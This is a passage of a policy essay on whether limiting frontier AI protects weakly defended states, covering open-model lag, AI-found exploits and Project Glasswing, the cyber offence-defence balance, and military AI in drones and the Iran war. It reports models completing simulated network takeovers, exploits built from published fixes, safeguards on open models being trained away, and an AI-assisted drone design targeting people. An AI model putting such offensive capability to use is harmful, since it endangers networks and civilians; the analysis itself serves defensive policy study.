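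A measured lag of four months means that the frontier passed the neighbours' current level four months ago. The neighbours may need longer than that to reach today's frontier, especially after a sudden jump. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On the day of the calculation, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

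These figures change the invented example of State A, whose neighbour B could do it 10 units of harm over 12 months, and which broke even if a limit delayed B by 4.8 months. If B can download the capability after 4 months anyway, the limit has to hold B back until month 8.8 for A to break even. Concentrating the harm in the early months now makes limits look worse, because the worst months have passed before B downloads anything. In that case, a limit must add about 5.5 months of delay if the lag is 4 months, and no limit lets A break even if the lag is 7 months.

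The calculation makes new limits look weak, but it also overstates the case for having no limits, because the existing lag is partly a result of restrictions already in force. American companies keep the weights of their best models private, and Washington controls exports of the best chips. If the leading developers published everything at once, B would have the capability from the first day. Compared with that, the 4 months B now has to wait would be worth 3.3 units to A if the harm is spread evenly, and about 5.6 units if it is concentrated early. Some of that benefit doesn't depend on government policy, because some companies would keep their weights secret for commercial reasons anyway.

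### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. An attacker who starts with a foothold inside has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations for defensive work, was the first model to do this. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) described tests in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The network has no defenders and sets off no alarms, so these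 results apply to small, badly protected companies.

With a lag of four to seven months from April, an open-weight equivalent should appear between August and November 2026. Andrew Strait of AISI gave a similar estimate in June, saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

Kimi K3 arrived slightly ahead of that period. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. With ten runs each, the difference between one success and Mythos Preview's three in April could easily be luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Kimi K3 averaged 17, about the same as Opus 4.6, a model from February, while the best American models had by then reached 28.5.

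Kimi K3 was even weaker at writing exploits, the code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In the most serious outcome, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that outcome, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of it.

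If that was the obstacle, it did not last long. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to call open models dangerous, but others also found GLM-5.3 strong for an open model. NIST rates it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company has recorded for an openly available model.

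So an equivalent did appear on time, at least for writing exploits. No result for GLM-5.3 on the 32-step attack seems to be public, and it is still unknown whether any open model can match Mythos Preview's three successes in ten. Safeguards will not stop attackers from using open models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

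Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working one-click exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying the code of security fixes, which was published before users had the update. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, agrees that GLM-5.3 has crossed the Mythos threshold. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) he stands by most of his earlier view that publishing Mythos in April would have sped up the trouble without causing a disaster, though a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October has made him nervous about that view.

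### What would lengthen the lag

A ceiling would probably lengthen the delay before followers catch up the most. Under the cap of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, a follower could not lawfully repeat a larger training run and would have to wait for better algorithms. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed about threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. The agreement's restrictions on research could extend that wait. But a cap would not remove weights that developers have already published. It would also have to count later training, because developers can add a lot to an old base model, as the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows.

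Tighter chip controls are less promising. The lags were measured with American controls already in force, and nobody knows how much shorter they would be without them. The controls may have held back some Chinese training runs, but they matter much less to a neighbour that only wants to run a finished model.

China could lengthen the lag by itself, because GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, the open models in these official tests, are all Chinese. In July 2026 Business Standard reported that China's commerce ministry had called in large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Legal scholars had also met to outline a law that might confine frontier systems to the home market. Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 the following month, after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. If Beijing did restrict exports, neighbours would have to rely on models published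 by developers elsewhere, such as Mistral, which Business Standard's columnist thinks has lost a lot of ground. Beijing could also keep supplying friendly governments privately, and India would gain little from a ban that exempted Pakistan.

Limiting frontier AI to a small club of developers does not stop the capability from spreading if one member publishes its model weights. A nuclear state that broke Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could help only one client at a time, and any material it handed over reduced its own stock. A developer that publishes weights makes them available to every government and criminal group at once, while keeping its own copy, and cannot recall them. It may also have good commercial reasons to publish, since customers like models that are cheap and easy to adapt. After publication, chip licences, inspections and guarded laboratories in the rest of the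 club would protect only the capabilities that this member had not yet matched.

The club would therefore need a rule against publishing models above some level of capability, and every member would have to enforce it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes such a rule for models with expert skill in virology. The two main holders, the United States and China, are far from adopting one for hacking skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not yet cover open models. China's developers publish some of their strongest models. The rule would also hurt the states it protects, because they use the same free models for their own defence and industry.

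## Cyber attack: whether restriction protects weakly defended states

Limiting frontier AI to a few developers usually delays a hostile neighbour's access to it by months. A weakly defended state gains most from that delay if somebody uses the time to repair the software the state depends on. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to selected defenders first.

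### Why growing investment can favour attackers first and defenders later

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the balance is 3 to 1, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio changes with the amount both sides spend, though some definitions treat it as fixed. For example, a wall along half a border does little because the invader can go round it, but a wall along the whole border gives far more than twice the protection.

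Their model of cyber attack counts zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. A program contains N flaws. The attacker's effort finds A of them at random, the defenders' effort finds D, and the defenders fix whatever they find. On average the attacker is left with:

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and the program's defenders put equal effort into finding them. If each side finds one flaw, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker is left with 0.9 unfixed flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker is left with 2.5. At nine each, the average falls back to 0.9, and at ten the defenders have fixed every flaw. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defenders after that.

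In real software, programmers keep adding code, and new flaws with it, and Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that fixes can introduce flaws too. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the curve would still have the same shape under reasonable changes to their assumptions. They add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders because a flaw that both sides find gets fixed. They call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous and expect defenders to win in the long run if their tools can find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

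A count of zero-days measures only how easily an attacker can get in. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of the offence-defence balance, including how much damage attacks do and how far they let one state coerce another. It questions whether a single verdict for offence or defence is very useful. A state that recovers from an attack in a day is safer than one that needs a month, even if both run the same faulty software.

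### Where a weakly defended state stands on the curve

In the model, the defender is everyone with an interest in fixing the program. For a popular operating system, that includes large software companies and many volunteers, and a poor state that runs it shares their place on the curve. For a customs database that one ministry commissioned, the defender is the ministry, which may not be looking for flaws. So a weakly defended state can be far along the curve for shared software but near the start for software made only for it.

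Murphy and Stone argue that the scaling argument fails for what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes slowly. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. The scaling argument, they say, assumes that defenders increase their effort when attackers do. In the formula, if the defender still finds one flaw while the attacker goes from finding one to finding nine, the number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 8.1.

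Murphy and Stone also explain why attackers have so far skipped such organisations when attacking them would earn little. A serious attack has needed trained people at most stages, and there are far fewer of them than there are vulnerable targets. AI that does the work of trained attackers makes those organisations worth attacking. Their argument is about companies, but it also fits a small state's ministries and hospitals. If limiting frontier AI to a few developers keeps skilled attacks scarce, it preserves some of the protection these institutions get from not being worth attacking.

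The protection that restriction gives weakly defended states is already weakening. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), hackers used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The World Bank also describes a 2026 case in which Amazon's researchers traced break-ins at 600 firewalls in dozens of countries to a group using publicly available AI tools. Neither group needed a restricted model, and withholding the most capable model can only stop attacks that need skills the public models lack.

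### Project Glasswing and its access list

Anthropic's launch text of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic reported the flaws it gave as examples to the software's developers, who fixed them. For many others, it published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, so that it can later prove what it had found without revealing the details before a fix is ready.

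Anthropic named eleven other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software were given access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. American government agencies also had access, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

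Other governments had uneven success in getting access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of the model within six days of the announcement (Farrell 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). Semafor reported in May that Anthropic had denied access to European Union regulators, but according to Chatham House, the EU was saying by 3 June that Anthropic had offered access after talks. Semafor also wrote that three Japanese banks had reportedly received the model after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Anthropic's announcements of April and June mention neither the refusal nor the banks, so both claims rest on press reports. If the report about the banks is right, diplomacy helped determine who could use the model to defend themselves.

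Farrell notes that the EU's AI Act gives regulators some powers over a model even before release, if the developer plans to sell it in Europe. Britain has no such law and depends on companies' goodwill, yet it was testing the model weeks before the EU had an offer. Legal powers over a market help little when the developer is not yet selling there.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 new organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) puts them in "more than 15 countries" but does not name the countries. The new partners are organisations such as power, water, health and communications providers and the companies that supply their software, so the figure is not a count of partner governments. A week later, Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that BT, the British telecoms company, was the first UK firm to join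 publicly.

Anthropic chose partners by the reach of their software, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion makes sense if the aim is to fix as much shared software as possible, but it means a small state's national systems will almost never qualify.

In October Anthropic moved the partners into a wider programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify. The programme includes Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States could use in September. Anthropic's note on the change lists no countries, so it is unclear how much the programme helps defenders abroad.

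### Shared fixes and late installation

The best argument that restriction protects states without frontier AI is that a few organisations can use a model to find flaws in widely used software, and everyone can have the repairs, while attackers lack the model. When a Glasswing partner repairs the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the fix is available to a hospital in Kenya on the same terms as a bank in New York. The hospital doesn't need access to the model.

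A security fix protects a hospital only once it is installed, and publishing the fix tells attackers roughly where the flaw was. Chatham House cites the 2017 worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted hospitals across England and reached more than 200,000 computers worldwide. Microsoft had published a fix about two months earlier. AI is making late installation more dangerous. GLM-5.3, for example, wrote working Firefox exploits from published security fixes.

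Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves this step out, because a flaw with a published fix is no longer a zero-day. An extension with invented numbers shows why the step matters. A program has 10 flaws, and defenders with a restricted AI model find nine and publish fixes for them. Without help, a weak attacker would find one of the 10 flaws and a strong attacker would find nine, but both can also learn about the nine fixed flaws by reading the fixes. The table shows how many flaws, on average, each attacker can use against a state.

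| Attacker | No defensive search | State installs all 9 fixes | State installs 3 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (finds 1 unaided) | 1 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Strong (finds 9 unaided) | 9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

A state that installs every fix is safer against both attackers. A state that installs three is somewhat safer against the strong attacker but much worse off against the weak one, because the published fixes reveal six open flaws that the weak attacker would probably have missed. In this example, the search helps a state only if the share of fixes it installs plus the share of flaws the attacker would have found unaided is more than one. These numbers assume the worst case, in which attackers can use every published fix. But even if the weak attacker can use only one fix in ten, it has about 1.2 usable flaws, compared with 1 if nobody had searched.

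This argues against careless searching more than against restriction. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, the weak attacker would have become a strong one. The slow state would have had nine flaws that the attacker could use before the fixes came out, and 6.9 afterwards. Under restriction, it has one before and 6.1 afterwards. Restriction is better than open release even for a state that installs few fixes, though most of the advantage disappears once the fixes are public. A ceiling that stopped anyone from training such a model would have left the slow state with one usable flaw throughout, at least against the weak attacker. States that cannot install fixes quickly have more reason than others to prefer a ceiling.

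Installing fixes quickly can also disrupt services. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated seven in ten websites. *An AI-found flaw knocks Australian sites offline* (2026), a digest from the Australian research institute ASPI, reports that Australian operators, including government bodies, took sites offline or limited access to them while they applied the fixes. The New South Wales government said none of its agencies had reported a breach.

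The next month, the American director of national intelligence linked an outage at the National Security Agency to the agency's work on the same flaws. According to press reports in ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), Wall Street executives and the agency told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems. A ministry with two technicians would presumably have more trouble handling such fixes.

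Shared fixes also don't protect software that only one state uses. Murphy and Stone note that even customers of the best-defended technology companies run enough in-house software to need security work of their own. Glasswing partners have no reason to examine one country's land registry, but an attacker who wants that country's data has a reason, and will eventually have a model good enough to examine it.

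### Does defence need AI as good as the attacker's?

Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, an essay on why middle powers should buy frontier AI from abroad, calls "having AI as good as your adversaries’" a precondition for effective national defence. He expects attackers to have nearly the best AI, through theft, ways around models' safeguards, and open models. He adds that research consistently finds better models more effective for both attack and defence, so a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts a security deficit. He writes that the balance between offence and defence remains uncertain, but may plausibly stay so close that small differences in capability would matter a great deal.

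If attackers rely on open models, however, the defender can download the same ones. A state whose neighbour uses GLM-5.3 can match it for little more than the cost of the hardware. By Leicht's argument, the state then needs parity with its neighbour, which costs much less than frontier access. It needs frontier access only if the neighbour has it too, perhaps because a holder supplies it or because the neighbour's spies have stolen a better model.

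Anthropic's experience also suggests that finding flaws is no longer the hardest part. By June its first 50 or so partners, which include some of the best-staffed software companies in the world, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking, reporting and fixing them. A state that has not installed last year's fixes would gain little from learning about more flaws.

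Security specialists at the World Bank prioritise simpler measures, which don't need a frontier model. Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* reports that they advise countries building digital public services to know what equipment they own, update it regularly, require a second proof of identity at login and teach staff to recognise common tricks.

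Leicht could reasonably reply that AI can do some of the work that poor states lack people for. Anthropic reports that many partners use Mythos Preview to write fixes as well as to find flaws. The World Bank's 2026 report argues that AI should bring the largest gains where skilled workers are scarcest, and poor countries are very short of security specialists. But the well-documented successes come from companies and agencies that already had experts to check the results, so the benefit to poor states remains a hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the same tools can also help attackers, which gives developers a reason to release them slowly.

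Basic security and shared fixes therefore matter more for most weakly defended states. Leicht's claim is stronger for states that already have good basic security and face a capable adversary, which is roughly the group he writes for.

### A state with access

A state whose agencies can use a frontier model can decide which software to examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives examples from the company's own access programme. Poland's response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. The EU's cyber agency found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, all now fixed. In a wider review, the software's maintainers assessed 88 suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

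The Polish case is good evidence even though OpenAI is describing its own product, because the fixes are public. The researchers directed the work and tested every finding on real equipment, so access helped a team that was already strong. A state with such a team gains from restriction while its access lasts, because its defenders have a tool that its neighbour must wait for. The gain ends if the holder withdraws permission, as Washington did in June for foreign users of newer models.

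### A state without access but with a working response team

A computer security incident response team warns organisations about new flaws, collects reports of attacks and helps victims recover. The World Bank helped Ghana set up a national team and a Cyber Security Authority between 2014 and 2023. According to the World Bank (2025), people have used the resulting contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists newer national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic.

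Restriction probably protects a weakly defended state best when it has an effective cyber defence team. Such a state receives the shared fixes free and has months to press hospitals and utilities to install them before its neighbours obtain an equivalent model. The weak point is its own software, which foreign defenders will not examine. The team can start examining it with open models, but an attacker may get to it first.

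Chatham House recommends that states without frontier AI strengthen an existing network that includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. Members would share information about threats and support response teams that work across borders. This would partly make up for a lack of access, because countries that have tested a model could warn those that have not.

### A state with neither

The World Bank's 2026 report counts more than 500 incident response teams in high-income countries, and six low-income countries with a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the main international association. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited the report in November 2026 as showing 500 teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income countries, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to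 respond* (2026). Some low-income countries may have a team outside the association. But the gap is real, and World Bank specialists quoted by Biometric Update say only 20% of low-income countries have response teams fully in place.

A state can have a cyber response team and still be poorly defended. Costa Rica had a national strategy, a responsible ministry and a response team when criminals attacked it in 2022 with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The government declared a state of emergency, and Biometric Update puts the losses at about 2.4% of GDP. A study by the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, found that the country lacked enough funding, an operational plan and an enforceable duty to report attacks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). Responding to the attack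 at ten institutions cost roughly 14 times what they had together spent on security the year before. The attack happened before AI models could hack well, so restricting AI would not have prevented it.

Restriction gives such a state only months, which is too little time to build its defences. The World Bank's work on the Kyrgyz government's team took from 2021 to 2024, and Ghana's programme ran for nine years. Restriction still delays skilled attackers, and the state may not be their first target. But published fixes pile up uninstalled, and once open models catch up, the unpatched flaws will be easier to exploit.

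Money for staff and equipment would help this state more than a stricter limit would. Moving public services to large hosting companies might help sooner, because those companies install most fixes themselves, and Murphy and Stone accept that customers gain some of the hosts' security. Most of the largest hosts are American, however, so the state would avoid some of its neighbour's attacks but depend more on a holder.

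## Autonomous weapons: what frontier limits reach and what they miss

Restricting the best models can delay cyber attackers, but many weapons that use AI do not need a frontier model. Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. It compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description of a target, so the person who launched it may not know what it will hit, when, or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on what a weapon does, not how it looks. An armed drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

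Armies use AI both on board weapons and at headquarters. On a drone, a small model can hold the course or pick out a vehicle in a camera image. At headquarters, a frontier model can read intelligence, propose targets and help plan strikes, which officers then order. Limits on frontier developers could change what happens at headquarters, but they have little effect on drones that run on small models.

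### Small models on cheap drones

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small team, apparently Russian freelancers, that started work on a swarm of first-person-view (FPV) drones in May 2026. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot normally flies into a target using video from the drone's camera. In the team's design, an image classifier sorted objects in the camera's view into enemy and friendly. A small language model on the drone then chose whether to attack, observe or return to base. If it chose to attack, guidance software steered the drone to the target and gave the command to detonate. "Person" was one of the target classes, and no human had to approve the strike.

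The team trained the classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, using a rented graphics processor. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even a week of training on one chip takes only about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is one sixteenth of the monitoring threshold in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, and far below the treaty's cap. The parts are just as hard to control. The Russian team used single-board computers, which are cheap and popular with hobbyists, and a weapons group in northern Yemen ran an open-source autopilot on a phone-class computer to guide a rocket. Licences for data-centre chips would not affect either purchase.

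Frontier limits do affect weapons engineering. Both groups used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to do software engineers' work. Anthropic blocked many of the Yemen group's requests and later banned both groups' accounts, which probably slowed them down. But the Yemen group already had a simulation toolkit that runs offline, and neither group used Anthropic's strongest models, so open models will presumably be able to do the same work soon, if they can't already. The evidence comes from Anthropic alone, and it does not show that either group fielded a weapon. The rocket's test flight seems to have failed, and the Russian team had got as far as simulations and code on real circuit boards. Anthropic also reports that models are steadily improving at simulated weapons engineering, such as building a drone that hits a moving target, so restricting access may matter more in future.

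The war in Ukraine shows that drones can spread widely without frontier AI. Neither side is at the frontier, and *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) puts Russia as much as four years behind the United States and China. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year. At roughly $500 each for basic models, these would cost a little over $2 billion, within the range Belfield expects for a single frontier training run.

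Human pilots fly most of these drones. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, quotes activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in wide use. Mahmood writes that the Ukrainian drones that damaged three data centres of the Russian company Yandex were autonomous, but doesn't say how much they did without human control. Both armies have a reason to make their drones more autonomous, because jamming can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone, and a drone that can finish its attack without that link is much harder to stop.

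The know-how also passes between countries that have no frontier developer. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking spy, probably working for the state, who stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. The spy used Claude for much of the hacking, so access restrictions might have slowed the theft. The security company Recorded Future (2026) says Russian drone technology and tactics could pass to Iran.

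The best-known reported use of autonomous weapons against a weaker opponent was in Libya in 2020, when forces of the Tripoli government sent Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones after retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel described the attack in March 2021, and Newstes' *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), relaying Reuters, calls it the first by autonomous drones. It is still disputed whether the drones chose their own targets, and the panel gave no count of deaths, so the case is weak evidence about what autonomy added. It is better evidence about supply, because a limit on frontier AI could not have kept these drones out of Libya. Neither Libya nor Turkey had a frontier developer, and the attack happened more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

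### Frontier models in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, surveillance video and other intelligence to help officers choose targets.

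The firmest evidence that frontier models played a part in the Iran war comes from a lawsuit over air pollution in Mississippi. On 15 June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, gave a sworn statement in defence of a power plant that supplies Elon Musk's company xAI. Anews' *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven's "frontier workflows" enabled American forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley credited the efficiency to a government version of xAI's Grok model. He was arguing that the military could not do without xAI, so he had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) points out that he did not explain how operators used it. He also identified none of the targets.

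It isn't clear which model Maven used in those four days. It first ran on Anthropic's Claude. Hours before the bombing began, the administration announced a ban on Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. But replacing Claude took time, and the government acknowledged in March that it was still using the model in the war, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

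Claude's role is known only from press accounts. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises two of them. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that Maven recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past results, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. The Wall Street Journal's sources, cited by The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, said the military used Claude to identify targets and simulate battles. The Post and the Journal agree on target identification, which makes that part fairly credible.

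The frontier model's contribution is harder to judge because Maven was already fast. A 2024 Georgetown University study of an American army corps found that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting output of roughly 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Without frontier models, the Pentagon would therefore still have had a very capable targeting system.

On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's role remains unproven. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing routines can make these mistakes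 happen faster.

The rapid strikes did not settle the war. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This should reassure states that fear conquest by a holder of frontier AI more than it reassures states that fear being bombed.

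### Would limits widen the gap with the holders?

Limiting frontier AI to a few developers would probably widen the military gap between states that have it and states that don't. If open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, as they did in hacking tests, armies that rely on them would not be far behind in model quality. But the limit would require a ban on publishing strong models, which would keep them from small states' own planners as well as from their neighbours. A stricter limit would restrain those neighbours more, but it would also leave the states with frontier AI further ahead.

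The model is only part of the gap, however. Anthropic caught someone linked to Iran using Claude to compile targeting handbooks on American warships. The user had to work from public material such as captions on military photographs, ships' broadcast signals and commercial satellite pictures, whereas Maven draws on a great power's classified intelligence. Equal access to Claude would not have given Iran the satellites or the missiles that Maven directs. Anthropic banned the account, so in this case an access restriction protected the navy of the state with frontier AI.

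A state that mainly fears a neighbour without frontier AI could still gain some months in which the neighbour's planners lack the best tools. Taiwan would get no such benefit. Anthropic found that a Chinese defence researcher had used Claude to build software for jamming radars and choosing which air defences to attack first, and had set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher had also connected the software to a model that runs on an internal network and that Anthropic cannot switch off. Any club that includes China would leave Chinese planners with frontier models of their own.

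A ceiling on frontier AI would slow the growth of the gap but not close it, because the armies of states with frontier AI could keep using their existing models, including those the Pentagon used in Iran.

These states also cannot rely on developers to restrain the developers' own governments. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours after the administration dropped Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic's chief executive had ordered the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Anthropic's conditions were also narrow. They ruled out strikes with no human decision, so the military could have followed them fully and still used Claude to find targets in Iran.

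### The Geneva talks and the White House Accord

Rules on autonomous weapons would cover the drones that limits on frontier AI miss. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The talks failed to produce rules in December 2021, when Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty.

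In November 2026 Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. None of the seven hosts a frontier developer. Ireland, one of the seven, had led the early campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years on an "instrument". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

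The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Two days after the conference, he repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons at an AI safety summit in Barbados, although military AI was not on its agenda, according to Berliner Zeitung. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a narrower ban that would cover autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

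Such a rule would forbid the Russian team's "person" class, but enforcing it would be difficult. Piloted and autonomous drones can look identical, and new software can turn one into the other. Factory-made weapons like the Kargu-2 would be easier to control because governments can license their export. The UN human rights office warns that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals will find them increasingly easy to get. A prohibition would not bind those groups, though it might shrink the legal market they draw on.

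Supporters could also negotiate without the objectors. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a vote of a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto. A resulting treaty would probably lack the countries that build the most advanced weapons, but it could still help two small neighbours that both signed it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force and no rules on autonomous weapons or AI-powered drones, whether armies or terrorists use them. Mahmood describes it as a set of promises about internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, meant to prevent cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An agreement about how companies test their models was never likely to affect drone workshops. The lack of rules on AI in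 military headquarters is more striking, because two of the signatories, OpenAI and Google, had agreed in May to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Do cheap drones help small states defend themselves?

Ukraine is the best argument against a broad ban on autonomous weapons. It faces a larger army and has made up for some of its shortage of soldiers and shells with drones that it mostly builds itself and can use without a licence from any holder of frontier AI. Drones also tend to favour the defender near the front, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. A small state that gave up such weapons while a stronger neighbour kept them would be worse off.

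But few small states resemble Ukraine, which has a large engineering workforce, foreign money and access, however uncertain, to an American company's satellite network. Most could not spend $2 billion a year on drones. The same weapons also help attackers. In Libya they were used against retreating fighters, and in 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, two much smaller states. Reuters lists Sudan among the conflicts where weapons with autonomous features cause concern. A government that mainly fears militias or long-range strikes on its power stations could easily lose more from cheap drones than it gains.

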